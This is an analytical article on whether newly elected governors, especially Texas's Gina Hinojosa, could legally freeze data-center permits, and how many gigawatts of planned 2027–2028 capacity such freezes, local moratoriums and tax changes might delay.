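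Hinojosa has already said that a governor can stop data centers without the legislature. In July, when she asked Abbott for an emergency executive order, she said that "he has the power to do it today", according to her campaign. Texas governors can suspend some procedural rules after declaring a disaster. If she relied on that power, she would have to convince a court that data centers had caused a disaster or were about to cause one.

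An ordinary instruction to TCEQ would face a different problem, because state law limits how long the agency can wait. Under the *Preconstruction Permit* section of the Texas Health & Safety Code, TCEQ "shall grant within a reasonable time" an air permit for a project that meets the legal tests, such as using the best available pollution controls. The word "shall" means the agency can't refuse a qualifying project because the governor dislikes it, though it can delay the permit for a reasonable time.

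How much time is reasonable? The Texas Water Code's *Time Limit for Issuance or Denial of Permits* (2026) generally requires a decision within 180 days of receiving an application or declaring it complete, whichever is later, though it exempts some permits. Abbott's freeze lasted eight weeks, so it would have used up less than a third of that period. Hinojosa's moratorium could easily go past it:

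1. TCEQ declares an application complete on 19 January, the day she takes office.
2. The 180 days run out on 18 July.
3. Most new laws don't take effect until 1 September, more than six weeks later.

Applications that were complete before she took office would reach the limit even sooner. A developer could then ask a court to order a decision. Large polluters need a federal operating permit in addition to permission to build, and Section 382.0542 of the Texas Health & Safety Code lets a court order TCEQ to act on certain overdue applications for these permits if its delay is "arbitrary or unreasonable". A judge might well accept a few months' wait for an audit that is relevant to the permit. Waiting for the legislature to pass a law is harder to defend, because TCEQ has to apply current law.

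Texas courts have considered a similar question before. In 2005 Governor Rick Perry, a Republican, ordered TCEQ to speed up permits for power plants, cutting the time for hearings from the normal year or so to six months. The power company TXU then planned several coal plants, and four groups of residents near the proposed sites sued. O'Rourke (2010), in *White says Perry fast-tracked unncessary coal-fired power plants*, reports that a state judge blocked the order in February 2007, finding that Perry had exceeded his constitutional authority by setting a deadline for the hearings.

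The ruling that a governor can't tell officials to decide faster helped opponents of pollution in 2007. Developers could now use the same argument against a Democratic governor who tells officials to stop deciding, and it would probably apply.

Still, it is a weak precedent, because a temporary injunction from one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. Perry's office dismissed it as the work of "a single liberal Austin judge" (Zeeble 2007). It also concerned judges at the State Office of Administrative Hearings, who hear evidence and make recommendations to TCEQ (Mottola 2007, *Dirty Coal Update*). Those judges have a stronger claim to independence from the governor than TCEQ's permit staff do. New owners soon bought TXU and dropped eight of its planned coal units, which removed most of the reason to keep fighting.

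Some conservatives object to this use of a governor's power whichever party benefits. *Texas Data Center Audit Raises Executive Authority Questions*, from Texas Policy Research, a think tank that favors limited government, criticized Abbott's August audit on these grounds. It accepted his questions about water, power and subsidies as legitimate but argued that the legislature should decide when lawful projects may go ahead. It also opposed laws that single out data centers and wanted the same rules for every large power user, including factories. Most of Hinojosa's proposals would not meet these standards either.

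The utility commission asked the legislature for more authority in July, which supports the think tank's point. It would have had little reason to ask if a letter from the governor could have granted that authority.

Hinojosa can probably pause permits for several months, particularly if TCEQ's commissioners cooperate. An agency that chooses to review applications more carefully is in a safer legal position than one following an order to approve nothing. An open-ended moratorium would be much more vulnerable in court, and a developer with billions at stake can afford to sue. These legal limits make the moratorium less frightening for investors than its wording suggests, although a lawsuit could take months.

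### Whether permits already issued are safe

Hinojosa's moratorium would apply to new permits, so a project that receives its permits before 19 January should be able to keep them. A new governor can get an agency to stop approving projects much more easily than she can get it to cancel an approval. TCEQ would need a legal reason to revoke a permit, such as a false statement in the application, and a company that had spent money relying on the permit would have a strong case in court.

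Stormwater approvals are less secure, since TCEQ suspended 17 construction approvals in October. But the agency could point to its staff's failure to check those applications. Suspending permits that staff reviewed after the freeze ended would be harder, though Public Citizen's complaint about the missing ERCOT results gives opponents an argument for it.

A developer with every TCEQ permit may still be unable to get power from the grid. Under its August pause, ERCOT also stopped giving data centers that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. WilmerHale's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks for Data Center Developers* (2026) reported on 1 September that ERCOT expected to need several months just to verify which projects qualified for Batch Zero, the grid study it had postponed. ERCOT no longer expected to deliver the results by its 9 April 2027 deadline.

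The wait had technical as well as political causes. Developers had submitted technical models of how their equipment would behave on the grid, and ERCOT had found that only 18% passed its first review. Most of the others would have needed more work even if no governor had intervened.

A site with no grid connection may avoid ERCOT's pause, so the pause makes air permits for on-site gas plants more valuable. If Hinojosa freezes air permits while ERCOT's process remains slow, new developers will have trouble getting power from either the grid or their own plants. A developer that obtained an air permit in December could still go ahead, so the rush to issue permits may help some companies a great deal but do little for the industry as a whole.

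Delays can also cause problems under contracts that developers signed before the rules changed. For example, a developer might borrow $2 billion to construct a building and promise to deliver it to a tenant, with power, by 1 June. If the building is finished on time but ERCOT won't let the utility supply it with power, the developer may be able to rely on a force majeure clause, which excuses a company when events outside its control prevent it from keeping a promise. If the clause doesn't cover a governor's order, the tenant might be free to leave, and the lender might refuse to pay out the rest of the loan.

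A state permit leaves several questions open for developers. In August, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) listed some that Abbott's audit had raised, including what would happen to a project that its utility had promised to serve but had not yet connected. Kearney and Crooks also reported doubts about whether developers would get back hundreds of millions of dollars in deposits for grid connections.

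Hinojosa's proposed water law could also affect projects that already have permits, because it might cover existing contracts. It would apply to "any water contract with data centers" that threatens a community's supply, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act*. Developers would probably argue in court that the state can't cancel signed contracts, and the Republican Senate could reject the law or limit it to new ones.

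### The other winners and Congress

Governors-elect in other states must also wait to take office. In Georgia, Brian Kemp remains governor until January, and he opposes the statewide pause that Keisha Lance Bottoms promised. As in Texas, developers with pending applications have good reason to finish them before the new governor takes office. A ruling on Texas's constitution won't settle whether Bottoms can pause projects without Georgia's legislature.

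The gap matters less in New York and Oregon, where the governors who froze permits won re-election. Developers in Ohio also gain less from hurrying, because they can start preparing to meet Amy Acton's conditions.

The House Democrats who called for the Sanders bill on 17 November put pressure on Jeffries and Schumer, the party's leaders in Congress, who had not endorsed a moratorium before the election. Winning a majority makes it harder for the two leaders to keep withholding their endorsement, because they can no longer blame Republicans if the bill never gets a vote.

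### The response from Trump and the industry

President Trump supported data centers as strongly after the election as before. On 6 November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his term for AI, and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it. He called data centers "GOLD" and said "only foolish leadership" would refuse them, Mollman reported.

The post was closer to his August warning that places rejecting data centers risked becoming "backwards and poor" than to his October advice to pay those places. Working with willing states is a realistic plan, because the president can't issue a Texas air permit. But it does little to help a company that has already bought land and ordered turbines in a state that has become unwilling.

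The White House also postponed a meeting of Trump's council of science and technology advisers planned for that Friday. Its members include the chief executives of Nvidia, AMD and Meta, whose companies had all just been through the sell-off.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, was more conciliatory than Trump. Dan Diorio, its head of state policy, said the industry would keep expanding but would work with residents and local leaders "to understand community priorities" and with policymakers "to earn trust". His statement included no specific concessions. Large companies had already agreed in March to pay for the power they need, so a new offer would have to address other complaints, such as noise, pollution and secret agreements.

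Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by writing that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Bickerton noted an earlier report that Musk's company SpaceXAI was exploring several projects in Texas, including turning existing warehouses into data centers. A converted warehouse needs less construction than a new campus, but it would still need a lot of power, so it could still depend on ERCOT or an air permit.

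### Markets after 6 November

The partial recovery on 6 November did not last. By 23 November the Nasdaq 100 was 19.8% below its October peak and would have had to rise about 25% to return to it. US shares then rebounded.

Texas resumed issuing permits by 16 November, ending the largest permit freeze, and the news was public by the next day. Chip shares still fell further, and Nvidia lost 23% in a single week. If fear of permit freezes had been the main thing holding down chip shares, the news from Texas should have helped them.

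Investors may have ignored the news because Hinojosa could freeze permits again in January, or because they agreed with TD Cowen that Abbott's rush would make her stricter. But either reason would explain a weak recovery better than another steep fall. Higher interest rates and the investigations into Nvidia are more likely causes of the fall, so the total November losses are weaker evidence of an election effect than the trading on 4 and 5 November.

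Company spending plans are a more direct test of whether the election changed the buildout, since a company that expects long delays should postpone some orders. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion before the sell-off because deliveries were late, not because of the election. In the statement, Diorio didn't say whether any company was reconsidering or delaying projects because of the vote.

Investors were also still willing to put new money into AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November in a record share sale, two weeks after the crash. Anthropic needs much more computing power to grow, so buyers of its shares were betting that companies could build enough data centers.

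The sale may also have hurt other AI shares. A fund that wants to buy into a large new company needs cash, and selling some of its Nvidia shares is an easy way to raise it. Chip shares could therefore fall in the same week as a record listing even if investors' overall appetite for AI hadn't changed. This competition for investors' cash threatens neoclouds more than Nvidia, because neoclouds need to keep raising money to build.

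## How much construction the proposed policies could delay

The new governors' policies could delay very little of the data-center capacity due in 2027 but much more of the capacity companies plan to open in 2028. Most of the 2027 buildings are already under construction, while work on most of the 2028 ones had not started by Election Day.

Barkin and colleagues expected 33.8 GW to open in 2027 in their top 20 states. About three-quarters of that was under construction by 1 November, which left roughly 8.5 GW to start and finish within 14 months. They forecast that national capacity would grow by a net 62.2 GW in 2028.

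### Why 2027 is mostly safe

Forecasts for 2027 look inconsistent because they cover different areas. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online in the US that year, a figure consistent with 33.8 GW in the top 20 states. Its forecast of more than 50 GW is for the whole world. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites the 50 GW figure in a passage about US development, so readers could easily mistake it for a US total.

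The forecast for 2027 is based partly on visible construction. Ontiveros and colleagues identified 40 partly built campuses totaling more than 24 GW. The Japanese bank Nomura also expected approval delays to affect 2028 more than 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).

The main uncertainty for 2027 is whether Gina Hinojosa's moratorium would cover half-built campuses in Texas. EconoTimes cites a CNBC report that the moratorium would exempt projects under construction. But *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) quotes her as wanting to stop "any approvals for any data centers" until new laws pass. Barkin and colleagues warned that a long freeze might cause a campus on a tight schedule to miss a 2027 opening.

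### The two scenarios for 2028

Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues calculated two extreme cases. If a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain about 30 GW of the capacity due in 2028. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, the figure would be 5.7 GW.

The actual results came close to the upper case. Texas accounts for about 18 GW, so Hinojosa's victory alone raises the total from 5.7 GW to nearly 24 GW. Candidates who promised a pause also won in Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico, which probably brings the total close to 30 GW.

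That total includes Ohio, where it is unclear how Amy Acton would impose her conditional moratorium. Rike and Buchanan cite a Bloomberg report that she can halt state permits by executive order once she takes office, but Thomas notes that she hasn't said whether she would.

Both totals measure the capacity in states whose governors favor a pause. Barkin and colleagues said the amount actually delayed would depend on which permits each project still needs and how long the pause lasts.

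### What each estimate counts

Other estimates after the election ranged from 30% of one year's additions to 191 GW, because analysts were counting different things.

Cleanview, where Thomas works, counted 158.6 GW of planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. That was 41% of the national pipeline, which implies a total of about 387 GW. The 40% that Stock and Thornton reported comes from the same data. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states, but it included leading candidates in races that were still undecided.

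The energy analytics firm Orennia counted 191 GW at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The table compares these counts with SemiAnalysis's high-end scenario and the UBS estimate that The Straits Times reported.

| Firm | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Orennia | 191 GW | Planned capacity facing new risk after the election |
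| Cleanview | 158.6 GW | Planned capacity in nine states with a governor or governor-elect who backs a pause |
| SemiAnalysis | About 30 GW | Capacity due in 2028 in affected states if every candidate who wanted a pause won |
| UBS | About 30% of 2028 additions | Capacity at risk from potential pauses |

The two largest figures include projects regardless of when they are due to open. Many will never open, so a moratorium would not delay them. Cleanview's pipeline is more than six times the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Requests to connect large users to US grids total more than a terawatt (1,000 GW), and SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority highly speculative. It says developers and landowners often announce projects without financing, grid studies or equipment orders.

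Applying UBS's 30% share to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 62.2 GW gives about 19 GW. According to Sina Finance's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆* (2026), UBS said in August that a halt in construction was unlikely, but that residents' concerns and state reviews of approvals, tax breaks and infrastructure costs would force the industry to change how it builds.

### How large Texas's share is

Estimates of Texas's share of the national buildout run from 20% to nearly 30%:

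- BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, said in August that Abbott's pause put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*.
- Cleanview counted 88.4 GW of planned capacity in Texas, or about 23% of its national total.
- CNN put a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure in the state.
- Barkin and colleagues expected Texas to provide close to 30% of the capacity added in 2028.

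These figures can all be right. BloombergNEF measured what one pause could delay, which may leave out Texas projects that didn't need ERCOT's approval. Cleanview counted plans for any year, while SemiAnalysis counted only what it expected to open in 2028. Texas would have a larger share of the 2028 total than of all plans if its projects were further along than those elsewhere.

The number of gigawatts depends much more on the choice of measure. Cleanview's count is less than a fifth of the 474 GW of connection requests at ERCOT, and SemiAnalysis expects only about 18 GW to open in 2028. The SemiAnalysis figure is the most useful for judging what a freeze in 2027 could delay.

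### Why local restrictions delayed so little

In September, SemiAnalysis expected local restrictions to delay 1.5 GW, only 7.5% of the capacity in restricted areas. An October update raised this to 2.3 GW out of about 21 GW, or 11%. Three projects made up the entire 2.3 GW.

According to Barkin and colleagues, most of the other projects were already protected from the new rule or would not need the affected approval until after the pause expired.

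For example, a county pauses rezoning for 12 months while three companies are planning campuses there:

- The first company's land already has the right zoning, so the pause doesn't affect it.
- The second won't have a grid connection until 2029 and had planned to ask for rezoning in two years.
- The third has bought farmland and needs rezoning next month. Only this company has to wait.

A map of restricted areas would include all three campuses. Davis and Olson's chart shows 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, but they concluded that local opposition was causing isolated bottlenecks and had not derailed the boom.

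A single large campus can change the 11% figure a lot. For example, one more delayed 1 GW project would raise it to almost 16%.

### A range for 2028

Applying SemiAnalysis's local rates to the 30 GW in affected states gives a low estimate, and UBS's share gives a high one.

| Method | Calculation | Capacity affected | Share of 2028 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September rate for local restrictions | 7.5% of 30 GW | 2.3 GW | 4% |
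| October rate for local restrictions | 11% of 30 GW | 3.3 GW | 5% |
| UBS's share at risk | 30% of 62.2 GW | 18.7 GW | 30% |

The high estimate is about eight times the low one. UBS's figure could come entirely from the 30 GW in affected states only if 62% of that capacity were at risk. That is possible, since "at risk" is a looser test than "likely to be delayed", but it is far above any share SemiAnalysis found under local rules.

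The low estimate assumes that a state freeze would miss as many projects as a county moratorium, which is doubtful. A more realistic estimate has to ask which projects need a permit during the freeze. The percentages below are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer changes with the length of the freeze:

1. The affected states have 30 GW due in 2028.
2. Suppose 70% of it still needs a permit that the state has stopped issuing. That leaves 21 GW.
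3. If the freeze is short, perhaps half of those projects need the permit before it ends, or 10.5 GW.
4. If 60% of those have too little spare time in their schedules, the freeze delays 6.3 GW.

During a longer freeze, more projects will need the permit, and fewer can wait for it without being delayed. If the last two shares both rise to 80%, the delayed capacity more than doubles to 13.4 GW, even though the freeze covers the same states.

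A delayed project may still open in the same year. If 12 GW is due to open evenly through 2028 and all of it runs six months late, the half due before July still opens by December, and only the other 6 GW slips into 2029. Projects delayed from 2027 would also open in 2028, offsetting some of that loss.

Construction would still grow in 2028 even under the high estimate. If all 18.7 GW slipped out of that year, the country would add 43.5 GW, more than the 38 GW SemiAnalysis expects in 2027. But adding 43.5 GW instead of 62.2 GW would be a large difference for a chipmaker whose share price is based on expectations of very fast growth.

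### Why a state freeze could delay more than a local one

A developer can sometimes avoid a county moratorium by building across the county line. A statewide freeze leaves only the option of building in another state, where the developer may have no land or power supply.

A state freeze can also hold up a campus already under construction, which county moratoriums usually spare. A developer facing a 150-day local pause can order equipment and schedule workers for day 151, but Abbott's and Hochul's freezes had no end date. BloombergNEF's analysts warned that the risk to Texas would grow the longer the pause lasted.

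According to Davis and Olson, SemiAnalysis found that New York Governor Hochul's order had delayed nearly 1 GW. SemiAnalysis's October total of 2.3 GW in delays left out the Texas permit freeze but may have included the New York order. If so, the order accounted for about two-fifths of that total, which also covered more than 300 local moratoriums.

But exemptions can make a statewide freeze much milder, as Hochul's exemption for projects with complete applications did. Hinojosa could also have fewer projects to stop if TCEQ issues permits before 19 January.

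### How a Texas freeze would affect one project

Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues estimated that Abbott's freeze would last about eight months if approvals stayed on hold until the legislature's regular session ended on 31 May, and close to a year if they resumed in late summer. Abbott has since ended that freeze. A new one that began when Hinojosa took office on 19 January would last about four and a half months if it ended on 31 May, or seven and a half if it ended on 1 September.

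Suppose a company is building a 600-megawatt data-center campus in West Texas that will run on its own gas turbines. TCEQ declares the company's air permit application complete on 1 December 2026 and needs five months to review it. The company then needs ten months to install and test the turbines. Without a freeze, it gets the permit on 1 May 2027 and has power on 1 March 2028, two months before the 1 May opening it promised its tenant.

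The outcome depends on when the freeze ends and whether TCEQ keeps reviewing applications in the meantime, as it did early in Abbott's freeze.

| | Freeze ends on 31 May 2027 | Freeze ends on 1 September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TCEQ keeps reviewing applications | Opens on time | Opens in July 2028, two months late |
| TCEQ stops reviewing them | Opens in mid-July 2028, more than two months late | Opens in mid-October 2028, more than five months late |

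In the best case, TCEQ finishes its review during the freeze and issues the permit on 1 June. The company loses a month but still gets the permit a month before it needs it. In the worst case, TCEQ resumes its review in September with more than three months of work left and issues the permit in mid-December.

The campus opens in 2028 in all four cases, so the freeze doesn't reduce the national total for that year. If it were due in September 2028, the worst case would delay it to February 2029.

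The backlog of applications after a freeze might also slow TCEQ down. But the general 180-day limit for this permit would run out on 30 May 2027, so the company could ask a court to intervene if the freeze lasted through the summer.

Hinojosa could therefore reduce the damage considerably without shortening the moratorium, by letting TCEQ's staff keep working on applications.

### Shortages that would delay projects anyway

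Many data centers were running late before any governor froze permits. In February, the research firm Sightline described power as a continuing constraint, though developers who had secured power and equipment early were opening sites quickly (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). In August, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported that power and other constraints were delaying even more projects than moratoriums were. Ontiveros and colleagues also list problems with labor, supply chains and fundraising.

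These delays overlap, so adding them together exaggerates the total. A campus can't open until it has everything it needs. If a freeze holds up its air permit for six months but its turbines are nine months late, the freeze may not delay the opening at all. If the turbines are only two months late, the freeze delays the opening by at most another four months.

Oracle's Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, shows how hard it can be to assign blame for delays. Davis and Olson report that the company took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays caused by local opposition, permitting problems and difficulty with the power supply. New Mexico has since elected a governor who promised a pause. If the project opens late, it will be easy to blame the new governor, although the project was behind schedule before the election.

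If chips run short, as Ontiveros and colleagues warned, construction delays would matter less, because chips meant for a stalled Texas campus could go to a finished building in Indiana. The country would then have about as much computing power as it would without the delays.

SemiAnalysis says it adjusts its forecasts for these problems, but the forecasts are still very ambitious. Adding 50 GW worldwide in 2027 would roughly match everything the world had built through 2024, and SemiAnalysis forecasts more than that for the United States alone in 2028. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter expected only about 25 GW to open in 2027, when SemiAnalysis's forecast was 43 GW. Ontiveros and colleagues dismissed his estimate as a "hunch", and their counts of actual buildings are better evidence. Still, the 18 GW gap between the forecasts is almost as large as the total that UBS considered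 at risk in 2028. If SemiAnalysis is too optimistic, some of the capacity that a freeze appears to delay would not have opened that year anyway.

### Moving to other states or abroad

Developers can also move blocked projects elsewhere. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that hyperscalers' $785 billion of capital expenditure "relocates" when a community turns down a data center. Iceotope sells to the industry, so it benefits from continued spending, but its argument makes sense for hyperscalers, which have the money to build in many places.

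Cleanview counted another 69.2 GW, or 18% of the pipeline, in states where the winning candidate wanted to change tax breaks or other rules but not impose a pause. That leaves about 159 GW, or 41%, in states outside both groups.

Moving takes time, however. A company that gives up on a Texas site in spring 2027 has to find land, get it rezoned, apply for new permits and join another grid's queue, so it would struggle to open the replacement in 2028. Moving therefore does more to protect the total for 2029 and later than the total for 2028, unless the company already has a second site ready to expand.

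Some companies can avoid a long wait for power. Fortune mentions fuel cells, sites beside operating nuclear plants, and former Bitcoin mines that already have access to power. Converting a Bitcoin mine could save years of waiting for a new grid connection, but few mines are likely to be large enough for a one-gigawatt campus.

Going abroad avoids American governors but not necessarily moratoriums. Korolov found that numerous jurisdictions around the world already had them.

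### Which policies are likely, and how much they would delay

The policies most likely to take effect would delay the least construction, with state permit freezes as the main exception. The table ranks the policies by expected delay in 2028, accounting for both likelihood and effect.

| Policy | Likelihood | Effect if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| State moratoriums and permit freezes | In force in New York and Oregon, and likely in Texas for at least a few months | Could delay several gigawatts, or more than ten if they last |
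| Local bans and moratoriums | Already common and almost certain to spread | Can stop a project but barely change the national total |
| Repeal of tax exemptions | Likely in Texas and possible in several other states | Raises costs and moves some projects |
| Cost-sharing conditions | Very likely, and already in force in some states | Adds cost and sometimes months |
| National moratorium | Very unlikely before 2029 | Would stop almost everything |

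State moratoriums and permit freezes would matter most in Texas because no other state has nearly as much data-center capacity due in 2028. Lasting moratoriums would probably need new laws, and Republicans kept control of the Texas Senate, 19 to 12, and of both chambers in Ohio. Freezes of a few months are therefore much more likely than pauses that last years.

**Local bans and moratoriums.** Voters approved nearly all the local restrictions on the ballot in November, so other towns have good reason to try them. Iceotope notes that communities have rejected plans with quieter equipment and closed-loop cooling, so better engineering may not win residents over. SemiAnalysis's results suggest that each restriction will still leave most projects unaffected. The effect could grow if bans replace temporary pauses, because a developer can't wait for a ban to expire.

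**Repeal of tax exemptions.** Rike and Buchanan report that most Texas senators support a repeal bill and that the incoming governors of Iowa and Nevada have pledged to end their states' tax breaks. A data center costs about $37 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview's estimates. If two-thirds of that is equipment subject to Texas's 6.25% sales tax, repeal would add about $1.5 billion per gigawatt, or 4%, to the cost.

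At 9% interest, the money tied up in a finished one-gigawatt campus costs about $3.3 billion a year. Losing the tax exemption would cost the owner about as much as leaving the campus idle for five and a half months. A company might build in another state to save that much, but it is unlikely to abandon a half-built campus.

Large companies have already accepted the principle behind cost-sharing conditions, and both parties support it. In Georgia, Democrats won a 3–2 majority on the commission that sets the terms Georgia Power offers data centers, so they can change those terms without the legislature.

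Conditions could even speed up construction if politicians trade them for faster approvals. Rike and Buchanan describe a bipartisan Senate bill that would make data centers of 20 megawatts or more pay the added cost of upgrading the power system, but would also speed up permits. That could be a good deal for a developer with plenty of cash, but a neocloud would find it harder because it would need to borrow more before earning anything.

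Trump's veto makes a national moratorium the least likely of the policies, but its effect would be so large that investors can't ignore it completely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it stops all 62 GW due in 2028, and a 70% chance that state freezes delay 6 GW. Multiplying each chance by the capacity gives an expected delay of 0.6 GW from the national moratorium and 4.2 GW from the state freezes.
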